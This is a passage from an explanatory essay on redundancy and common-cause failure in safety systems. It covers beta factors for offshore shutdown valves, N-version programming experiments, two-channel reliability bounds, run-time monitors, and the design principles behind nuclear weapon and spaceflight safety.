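Every proposed value is at least twice the earlier one. In the two-valve example, raising β from 5% to 12% cuts the second valve's gain from about 18-fold to 8-fold. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

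Many of the shared failures among shutdown valves came from a single mistake applied to a whole group. Eleven valves failed to close because the plant had installed a type that opens when it loses power or pressure, where it needed a type that closes. Poorly designed hydraulic connections made 19 others close too slowly. In another event, oxidised gaskets and a creased spring prevented all the emergency valves on a facility's risers (the pipes that connect it to the seabed) from closing at low pressure, although they closed properly at the higher pressure of normal operation. Adding more valves of the same type would not have helped in any of these cases.

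Maintenance also caused shared failures. Technicians set the measuring range of three pressure transmitters the wrong way round. Staff at two facilities misunderstood the switches that set the range of their flame detectors and accidentally disabled two detectors at each. For shutdown valves, the team weighed all the evidence and attributed 45% of the problem to design, 35% to operation and maintenance, and 20% to the environment. These percentages are partly subjective because many events had more than one cause.

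Staff often repaired failed components one at a time without looking for a common cause. They replaced failed detectors with similar ones, or lubricated a stuck valve until it passed its test. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test together, and the notifications mentioned slow shafts and a need for lubrication. The same six failed again two years later, and nobody investigated further. Lundteigen, who took part in the study, says repeated failures like these partly explain the high values of β.

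The same study includes similar-looking failures that involve a shared component. During a fire, several emergency valves at one facility closed too slowly. All of them relied on one hydraulic power unit, which technicians had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues recommend that designers model such a component as a separate possible source of failure, because it may be a single-point failure that no value of β describes properly.

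### How firm the figures are

The 12% for shutdown valves is a judgement based on three estimates that differ widely. Of the 279 failures, 211 were individual and 68 were shared, and the shared failures came from 12 events. Dividing 68 by 279 gives a β of 24%, but this exaggerates the risk to a pair because one large event can contribute many failures. Treating each event as the failure of just two valves gives (2 × 12) / (211 + 2 × 12), or 10%, which can be too low because it ignores how many valves the larger events disabled.

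A third method estimates the chance that, when one component fails, another particular component in its group fails with it. The team gave the most weight to this method, which produced an estimate of 16%. It requires the number of components in each group, which the records did not show. The team assumed that each group had as many components as had failed together in the largest shared event for that type of equipment. For level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, they assumed groups of nine and got an estimate of 18%. If the groups had contained 18 transmitters, the same data would give about 8%.

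Most of the valves were also not in redundant pairs. The team counted simultaneous failures anywhere in a facility, including failures of valves on separate sections of the process. Two valves side by side on one pipe may share more causes of failure than the valves in that count, or fewer if the designers took care to separate them.

Other choices lowered the estimates. The team left out failures with a common cause if they appeared in different test intervals, and Lundteigen notes that doubtful cases did not count as shared. It also excluded 34 failures of an old flame detector that one facility had since replaced, although it acknowledged that poor design might have made them a shared failure.

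The largest uncertainty in estimating β for any one plant is how much it varies between plants. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% at some facilities to 40% at the worst. In the example, a β of 40% would make two valves only 2.5 times as dependable as one. The researchers therefore advise plants to adjust the average using a checklist of each equipment type's known causes of failure and the defences in place. The study has no values for the logic units that process the signals, because the facilities did not record those units' failures consistently enough.

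SINTEF's 2021 handbook still bases its β values on the same 12,000 notifications, although its failure rates draw on a much larger collection. For level transmitters, Ottermo and colleagues give a β of 10%, below the 15% proposed in 2015 but above the 6% used before. They also raise the rate of dangerous undetected failures from 1.0 to 1.9 per million hours, mainly because of more operating data and the difficulty of measuring levels in demanding conditions. Multiplying each rate by its β gives 0.06 shared failures per million hours with the 2013 figures and 0.19 with the 2021 figures. The main part of the risk for a pair of level transmitters has therefore roughly tripled, while β has risen by two thirds.

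## Adding a simple second channel of a different design

Two identical valves can jam for the same reason, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. The usual remedy is *diversity*, or giving the channels different designs, principles or teams. For software, researchers proposed in the 1970s that separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, with a vote among the outputs. Interest in the idea has returned now that AI models write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification. The gain depends on whether separately written programs fail independently.

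### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

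Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall, but it failed on all 323 cases where one Virginia program failed.

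Some of the shared failures came from similar mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half involved two or more programs.

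Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 tests were too few and that the task was too small. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with stricter rules, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The stricter UCLA study counted identical faults and did not test for independence, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programs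 less room to differ.

Their best evidence is a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's. Its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Neither experiment used professional programmers or large programs, so the size of the effect in industry is uncertain.

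Knight and Leveson found that voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times. Mark Joseph, another of the critics, objected that these figures count a vote as failed whenever two programs are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. His objection matters for programs with many possible outputs, where a disagreement can reveal the error, but it matters little for a decision about whether to stop, because two programs that both get a yes-or-no question wrong give the same answer.

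According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 families, though certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the software versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies used different types of processor among their redundant computers.

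Even identical copies of a program sometimes fail separately. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy tolerated 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults appear only when the machine is briefly in a particular state. A second copy does not help when the program applies the wrong rule.

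### Why some demands defeat both programs

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend an earlier explanation for these shared failures, which is that some demands are harder than others. Define the difficulty θ of a demand as the chance that a program developed by a given method fails on it. Averaging θ over all demands gives the PFD. For channels A and B:

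P(both fail) = PFD_A × PFD_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties, which is positive when demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because the sensors give conflicting readings. Suppose also that each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands, independently of the other, and never on the rest.

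PFD of each channel: 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³

Product of the two PFDs: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

Actual chance that both fail: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

Covariance: 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶ = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵

When channel A fails, the demand must be a hard one, so B's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%. Adding B therefore makes the function ten times as dependable instead of a thousand times, about the same gain as with a beta factor of 10%.

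Developing the channels by different methods can lower the covariance by making different demands hard for each. If only half of A's hard demands are also hard for B, the chance of joint failure falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If none are, the channels never fail together and the covariance is slightly negative. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) accept in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* that this is possible in theory, but they know of no way to claim it with high confidence for a particular system.

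Directly measuring how often both channels fail together takes too many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻³ requires about 4,600 representative demands without a failure, and 10⁻⁴ requires 46,000. At that rate, 10⁻⁶ would take 4.6 million. In some cases, partial knowledge of the channels can help. For a software channel paired with a hardware channel, *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives an upper limit on the probability that both fail together from the software's overall PFD and the way difficulty varies for the hardware, which engineers are more likely to know.

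### A second channel that may have no faults

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and many functions beyond shutdown. Nobody could plausibly claim that the code was free of faults, so assessors required a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

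Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, treat the two kinds of channel differently. Channel A is complex and has a PFD. Channel B is simple enough that it may contain no design faults at all, so they describe it by the probability that it is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. Either channel can stop the system, so a demand goes unanswered only if both fail.
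2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. An imperfect B might still work on many demands, but the calculation assumes the worst, that it fails whenever A does.
4. Whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it and does not change from one demand to the next. For known values of the two probabilities, it therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the probabilities can be multiplied.

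P(system fails) ≤ PFD_A × P(B is imperfect)

If channel A has a PFD of 10⁻³ and there is a 10⁻² chance that channel B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 on average.

Hard demands no longer make the multiplication invalid, because it already allows for the worst possible overlap between the faults in A and B. Suppose there are a hundred possible versions of B, of which 99 are perfect and one is faulty. With any of the 99, the system never fails. With the faulty one, assume that every demand that defeats A also defeats B, so the system fails as often as A alone, with probability 10⁻³. The average failure probability over the hundred versions is therefore 10⁻⁵.

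The average does not describe any single plant, because each plant's system either never fails from design faults or fails with a probability of up to 10⁻³, depending on its particular B. The assessor does not know which case applies.

A channel is imperfect if there is at least one demand on which it would fail, however rare that demand is. The probability that a channel is imperfect is different from its PFD. A channel with a PFD of 10⁻² fails on average once in a hundred demands, while a channel with a 10⁻² probability of imperfection has a 99% chance of never failing. Littlewood and Rushby count only violations of critical safety properties, so a wrongly formatted log entry would not make B imperfect. They also exclude failures from worn or broken hardware, which must be estimated with the calculations for random faults.

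Evidence that B is perfect can come from a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. If testing or proof reveals a fault, the claim of perfection no longer holds and engineers must replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

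A proof cannot show that the specification describes the right behaviour. If the engineers misunderstood the hazard, both channels may be wrong, and a shared sensor can mislead both. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these shared causes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PFD_A × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause faults. The total in the example is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. In a second example, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lowers B's chance of imperfection to 10⁻³, but the total falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Further work on proving B correct would barely lower the total, so checking the requirements and separating the sensors would be a better use of effort.

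### Doubt about the two numbers

Assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misread the requirements, an assessor should also trust B less. Littlewood and Povyakalo derive a rule that holds however the doubts are linked. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds to get a bound on the system's PFD, and adds the two doubts to get the maximum doubt about that bound. For example, an assessor who is 95% sure that A's PFD is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% sure that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻², can be at least 90% sure that the system's PFD is below 10⁻⁷.

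The same beliefs allow an average PFD as high as 0.05, because the assessor has said nothing about the remaining 5% of doubt, in which A might fail on every demand and B might be certain to be imperfect. This average is the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand, so a claim of 10⁻⁷ "with 90% confidence" can hide a serious risk.

Firm upper limits greatly reduce the problem. If the assessor is also certain that A's PFD is at most 10⁻³ and B's chance of imperfection is at most 10⁻¹, the largest part of the average is 0.05 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. (Littlewood and Povyakalo print 1 × 10⁻⁵ for this example, but their formula gives about half that.) The result depends on those limits, so they need evidence of their own.

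Testing alone provides little evidence of perfection, because a long run without failures could mean either that channel B is perfect or that its faults are extremely rare. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, note that even an infinite number of successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection if the starting assumptions are weak enough. They therefore define a *quasi-perfect* channel as one whose probability of failure on demand is below a small threshold ε. For a reactor that makes about 100 demands on its protection system in its lifetime, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁴ to give a 99% chance of no failures.

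This makes the claim easier to support but weakens the bound, which becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − P(B is not quasi-perfect)) + PFD_A × P(B is not quasi-perfect)

With 10⁻³ for A, 10⁻² for B and an ε of 10⁻⁴, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times as high as under the original definition. A smaller ε brings the result back towards the original bound but requires more evidence.

In one example, Zhao and colleagues start from a 22% chance that B is perfect, because six of the 27 programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment never failed. They set ε at 10⁻⁶. After a hundred thousand tests without a failure, the bound on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect falls only from 78% to 74%. After ten million, it falls to about 0.01%. An ordinary program is therefore unlikely to qualify as channel B through testing, and most of the confidence in B has to come from its simplicity and from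 proof.

### When the second channel stops the system needlessly

Channel B can also cause spurious trips. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these separately, since a channel can be perfect in one respect and not the other. A program that always orders a stop would never miss a demand, but it would be useless. They bound B's contribution as follows:

Rate of spurious trips from B ≤ rate if B is imperfect in this respect × P(B is imperfect in this respect)

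If B has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would trip the system twice a year, it adds an average of 0.02 spurious trips a year. To compare designs, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and add the results. A needless reactor shutdown mostly costs money, but some systems have no harmless way to stop.

### Switching from a complex controller to a plain backup

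*Run-time assurance* adapts the two-channel idea to machines that have to keep operating, such as aircraft in flight. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, runs the machine. A small verified monitor checks a few safety rules and hands control to a simple backup controller before the machine breaks one.

Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. The backup's only task is to brake and hover. The monitor must switch while there is still room to stop, so it needs the drone's speed v, its braking rate a and the delay t before braking starts:

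switch when distance to the boundary ≤ v × t + v² / 2a

At 15 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the drone needs 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 96 metres. The rule is short enough for engineers to check thoroughly, whatever the complex controller does.

Littlewood and Rushby analyse a closely related design for aircraft, in which a monitor raises an alarm and other systems take over. Guidelines for commercial aircraft allow a function of the highest criticality, level A, to combine a level A monitor with a main channel developed to the less demanding level C. Some pacemakers and defibrillators similarly back up complex software with a simple "safety core" made only of hardware.

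For a monitor, the bound uses rates instead of a PFD. If the main controller would break a safety rule once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, the monitor misses at most one violation per million hours on average. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate rate for failures of shared parts, such as sensors. In run-time assurance, a backup that fails 1% of the time when it has to take over adds one violation per 100,000 hours, ten times the bound for violations the monitor misses.

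The monitor may have to meet a stricter requirement for false alarms than for missed violations. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a 10⁻³ chance of imperfection is acceptable for missed violations, but that false alarms with serious consequences could require 10⁻⁶. Extensive testing without a false alarm could relax that requirement to about 10⁻³.

An American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. One of its monitors was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data connection had failed, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The resulting automatic reset temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that its software met the specification would not have prevented the incident.

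Measures against false alarms can also suppress a valid warning. On 8 February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

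Some hazards have no simple measurement of this kind. To enforce a rule against flying over crowds, a drone's monitor must recognise people in camera images, including in poor light and from unfamiliar angles. An image classifier will sometimes be wrong, so engineers can estimate its PFD but cannot plausibly claim it is perfect. The main controller may misread the same images, which brings back the covariance between the two channels. Designers can avoid this by using a cruder rule, such as keeping the drone out of every mapped public square. The monitor stays simple, but it will turn the drone away from empty squares and miss a crowd that gathers in a field.

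## Arming controls that require several independent conditions

Unlike a monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary, which must act when one condition is met, an arming control must do nothing until several are met. Its designers assume that no accident will meet them all at once. When an American bomber broke up over North Carolina on 24 January 1961, the accident met nearly all the conditions for arming a bomb it carried.

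### What the crash did to each bomb

A B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each was returning to its base near Goldsboro with a fuel leak in its right wing. It was on airborne alert, the Cold War practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. The pilot lost control, apparently because part of a wing broke off, and five of the eight crew members survived. The survivors reported that both bombs were still aboard when they bailed out, with all the switches at "safe", according to *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961). Bickelman was investigating for Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and firing systems.

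Both bombs then broke loose. Pins held each bomb's arming rods in place, and before a real attack the crew could pull the pins from the cockpit with a lanyard. The force of the break-up pulled the lanyards and removed the pins, so the rods came out as the bombs fell away, as they do in a deliberate drop to start the arming sequence.

The first bomb went through almost the same sequence as it would have in an attack. The batteries came on, pressure-sensitive switches closed during the fall, the timer ran to its end and the parachute opened. When the nose hit the ground, another switch sent the signal to fire. But one switch inside the bomb, which the crew would have set to "arm" from the cockpit in an attack, was still at "safe", and the bomb did not detonate.

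The second bomb's parachute never opened. The bomb hit the ground after its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds, too soon to start the high-voltage battery, and buried itself at least 15 feet deep. When investigators dug out its safety switch, the indicator pointed to "arm". The impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the switch, but the contacts had apparently never moved to the armed position. Bickelman reports that the recovered parts ruled out a detonation of the conventional explosive, although people at the site had first thought it went off because of the crater. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review which states that the explosive did go off.

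### Four safeguards and one switch

Bickelman concluded that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, and described the switch that did not fail as the primary safing device. Sandia analysts were more concerned in a second report from the same month, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). They were worried by the lanyards and wanted a modification to remove them, which was already under way, done quickly on all similar bombs on airborne alert.

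Parker Jones, also of Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms, of which one did not work in the air and two were defeated by the break-up. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch", which turned on a 28-volt signal. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit during a break-up could supply the same signal, and he judged the bomb not safe enough for airborne alert.

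The two conclusions are compatible because Bickelman checked whether each part had worked as its designers intended, while Jones asked whether the design was adequate for an aircraft that might break up in flight. Jones's doubts about the switch had some support. In an internal film transcribed by Wellerstein, Sandia engineers recalled that switches of this kind had operated by accident about thirty times. That is a poor record for the last remaining safeguard, although it can't be converted into a probability for Goldsboro without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long.

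Counting safeguards understates the risk when one crash can defeat several of them. The National Security Archive reports that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the chance of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon needed "four separate control mechanisms" to operate. Suppose each of four safeguards has a 1% chance of failing in a crash. If they fail independently, all four fail in one crash in 100 million. If one does not work in the air and the crash defeats two more, the chance that all four fail is the last safeguard's 1%, which is a million times higher.

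Several of the devices in the first bomb also checked for much the same thing. The pressure switches, timer and arming rods all responded to the bomb leaving its aircraft and falling, which happened in the crash. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) lists among the main lessons of the period that accidents often imitate the conditions in which a weapon is meant to be used. Another altitude or motion sensor would have added little protection, because the crash would probably have triggered it too.

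### The Walske criteria

On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland and spread radioactive material over the sea ice. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day. In March, Carl Walske, who chaired the military committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives them as follows:

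- In normal conditions, the chance must not exceed one in a billion (10⁻⁹) over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million (10⁻⁶) per accident.

Normal conditions are those in which the weapon must work reliably, such as storage and routine flight. After a fire or a crash, it no longer has to work, but it must remain safe. A detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

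The first limit applies over each weapon's lifetime, and the second applies to each accident, however often accidents happen. For ten thousand weapons that each last ten years, the first limit allows an average of one detonation in a million years. The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If every weapon involved had just met the second limit, the combined chance of a detonation would have been about 32 in a million.

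Both limits cover malfunctions before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which in Walske's letter was the acceleration of a launch. They do not limit the chance of an unauthorized launch.

Before this, analysts had calculated the risk by assuming how damaged parts would behave, for example that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis, and that a short circuit might instead cause further damage with unpredictable effects. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, reports that in later tests, cables, circuit boards and safety switches behaved unpredictably in accident conditions and could let electricity through to the firing circuits.

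Designers could not list every accident in advance. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat. Wolfgang says the designers had not foreseen that combination. Sandia therefore looked for design principles that would work without a complete list of accidents.

### Four design principles

*Isolation* means surrounding the parts essential to a detonation with a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but unusable, so the barrier needs a gate that opens on command. The other principles concern what opens the gate and what happens if the barrier fails.

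*Incompatibility* means that an accident is very unlikely to produce the command. Twenty-eight volts was a bad choice of command because aircraft power systems supply it, and Plummer and Greenwood note that in a fire it can easily reach a safety switch. Sandia replaced the voltage with a sequence of events, often 24, each of which is one of two kinds. A mechanical lock checks each event as it arrives, and in most designs one wrong event jams it. A source that generated each event at random would get all 24 right about once in 17 million attempts (2²⁴).

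Damaged equipment does not behave randomly, however. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) argues that wiring and circuit layouts make some outputs more likely than others, in ways that nobody can fully determine. For instance, a damaged circuit might send the same pulse repeatedly. Designers therefore choose sequences that damaged equipment is less likely to produce by accident, instead of assuming that every sequence is equally likely.

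The equipment between the sender and the lock must not store the sequence. If a computer along the way held all 24 events, a single fault could send them in order and satisfy all 24 conditions. Keeping the sequence out of this equipment lets engineers concentrate on the sender and the lock, because they do not have to show that every cable and circuit in between fails safely.

*Inoperability* requires a part essential to detonation to fail permanently before the barrier does. Designers call this part a weak link and the lock a strong link. A common weak link is a capacitor whose materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so that a fuel fire disables the weapon before its locks fail. Wolfgang compares this to a race between an ice cream bar and a steel padlock. The weak and strong links must be close together for this to work. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation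 of these designs they sometimes were not, so a local hot spot could have damaged the lock before the capacitor failed.

*Independence* was not one of Walske's requirements, but Sandia uses it to meet them. Donnell gives the rule as at least three safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. Wolfgang illustrates it with a simplified weapon that has three switches, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing:

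| Situation | Protection that remains | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | An ordinary safety switch and two strong links | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ |
| Crash in which a power line touches the weapon | Two strong links; the calculation assumes the ordinary switch is lost | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ |
| The same crash followed by a fire | The weak link, which must fail before the strong links do | 10⁻⁶ required |

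The crash calculation does not count the ordinary switch as a safeguard, because the switch was not designed to survive a crash. Jones used the same approach for Goldsboro, asking how many safeguards would still work after the aircraft had broken up.

### Testing two parts instead of one

One switch with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ could in principle meet the limit for accidents. Wolfgang argues that such a switch would be much harder and more expensive to build, and almost impossible to verify. The tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the weapons would ever need. Two switches that each have a failure probability of 10⁻³, and must both open before energy can pass, meet the same limit in theory, and a test programme can feasibly verify 10⁻³.

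The benefit of using two switches depends on their failing independently. If the second switch fails in 1% of the accidents that defeat the first, both fail in one accident in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. At 19%, the figure the NRC used for the second breaker at Salem, both would fail in about one accident in 5,000. Testing the switches separately cannot show how often one accident would defeat both.

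Evidence of independence has to come largely from the design. *Evolution of the Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Design Safety Principles*, a 2018 Sandia tutorial by Brewer, describes layers of safety features "each having independent failure causes". For this reason, the two strong links are generally different kinds of mechanism. Plummer and Greenwood would also like each strong link to have its own weak link, but report that designers have not always found the space. A separately funded and managed safety group reviews each design and lists where it departs from the principles.

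Donnell goes further than Wolfgang and holds that testing cannot establish the safety of the whole weapon. Test facilities cannot reproduce all the specified accident conditions, the tests destroy the hardware, and no number of tests would cover every possible accident. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore mainly a claim about the design, supported by tests of its parts. The case for a simple second channel in a reactor likewise rests mostly on simplicity and analysis.

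Applying the principles to existing weapons took decades. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed modification or retirement. In a history published by the National Security Archive (2022), the Sandia safety engineer William Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions". In 1998 the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links of this type. Plummer and Greenwood explain that the firing systems in those weapons had no room for them.

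### Keeping out people without authority

Spray and Cooper note that the sequence that opens a strong link is usually fixed and unclassified. It can be public because it is meant to be hard to produce by accident. A person who knows it and has access to the right equipment could still send it, so preventing deliberate misuse requires another safeguard.

Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) treated deliberate unauthorised detonation as a separate problem. At the time, the United States was placing weapons overseas and preparing to train allied forces to use them. The report recommended a two-man rule, under which nobody could have access to a weapon alone, and controls that required a code. While helping to complete the report, Stevens noticed that training manuals were detailed enough to show a disloyal reader how the weapons worked. He recommended that the manuals contain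 less detail and go to fewer people.

The coded control became the *permissive action link*, a lock that blocks arming until somebody enters a secret code. President Kennedy ordered these locks installed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Different people in different places can hold the weapon and the code, so someone who steals the weapon still needs the code to use it. The lock adds little protection against a crash unless its designers also make it withstand one. A strong link with a public sequence may survive a crash but cannot keep out a trained person.

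Two-person rules address the case where someone already has access. Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, added a second cockpit switch so that another crew member had to confirm that the crew intended to release a bomb. A two-key control like this makes wrongful release less likely only to the extent that the two people judge independently. If both are acting on the same false order, the second person offers little protection.

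A two-person rule also fails if one person can tamper with the equipment that enforces it. The National Security Archive recounts a safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile, which found that one knowledgeable crew member could launch a missile by tampering with its circuits. The Navy proposed changes, but Walske and an Atomic Energy Commission official considered them insufficient. The Navy eventually had to change both hardware and procedures across the fleet, which cost millions of dollars.

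### Never without authority, always when ordered

Wellerstein credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with summarizing the basic conflict: a nuclear state wants a weapon that always detonates when ordered and never at any other time. Like a second key, each added lock helps prevent a detonation nobody ordered but makes an ordered one less reliable.

The safest early design kept the nuclear material out of the bomb until shortly before use. A crash could then set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear detonation. The United States switched to weapons with the material sealed inside, partly because inserting it would take too long if an attack came without warning. For years, the Navy had the local commander keep a removable component of its shipboard weapons. Stevens writes that this arrangement was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because of the delay.

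Military commanders and weapon designers both described the choice as a compromise. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, wrote in 1959 about finding "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. A Sandia study from the same year called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The 1961 Sandia Corporation report also aimed for a satisfactory balance between peacetime safety and operational needs.

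Commanders can also restore readiness by weakening a lock after it is installed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it feared not having the real codes in a crisis. The Air Force has denied that anyone ever used such a code to enable a missile, but this leaves open whether the locks were set to zeros.

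Better design can ease the conflict between preventing accidental arming and allowing authorized arming. A strong link must require pulses in an exact sequence, but it can accept wide variation in each pulse. A weak battery or long cable then need not block a valid command, and the correct sequence is no easier to produce by accident. A two-person rule has no comparable adjustment because it always depends on a second person being available and willing.

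### Counting inhibits in spaceflight

NASA's safety policy for Space Shuttle payloads required at least three independent *inhibits* against any function whose accidental operation could be catastrophic, such as a satellite's rocket motor firing near the shuttle. An inhibit is a physical break between an energy source and the function, such as an open relay between a battery and an igniter or a closed valve between a fuel tank and a thruster. Two inhibits were enough for less severe hazards. Where three were required, the crew or ground controllers had to be able to monitor at least two of them.

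Under this policy, inhibits are independent if no single credible failure, event or environment can remove more than one of them. By that test, the Goldsboro bomb had fewer than the four safeguards Jones counted. One did not work in the air, so it does not count. The break-up defeated two others, so those count as one, and the switch brings the total to two. If the break-up could also have sent 28 volts to the switch, as Jones thought credible, the switch would not count separately and the total would be one.

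The same test applies when a computer commands the inhibits. Suppose three relays stand between a battery and a rocket igniter, and one computer can close all of them. If a relay sticks closed, the other two still block the current. If the computer wrongly runs its firing sequence, all three close, so against that error they count as a single inhibit. Under its policy, NASA did not count the device that operates an inhibit as an inhibit. It assumed that a single fault could make a computer lose control of a hazard, unless independent computers ran separately developed programs. It also required at least one means of control that did not depend on the computer system.

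A dispute over the Army's Pershing II missile in the 1980s involved a similar weakness. In computerised launch exercises, the countdown ran until one second before take-off. Stevens believed that this could contribute to a deliberate unauthorised launch and formally dissented from the Army's plan. The solution was a separate device on the missile's first stage that kept it safe until a coded signal arrived.

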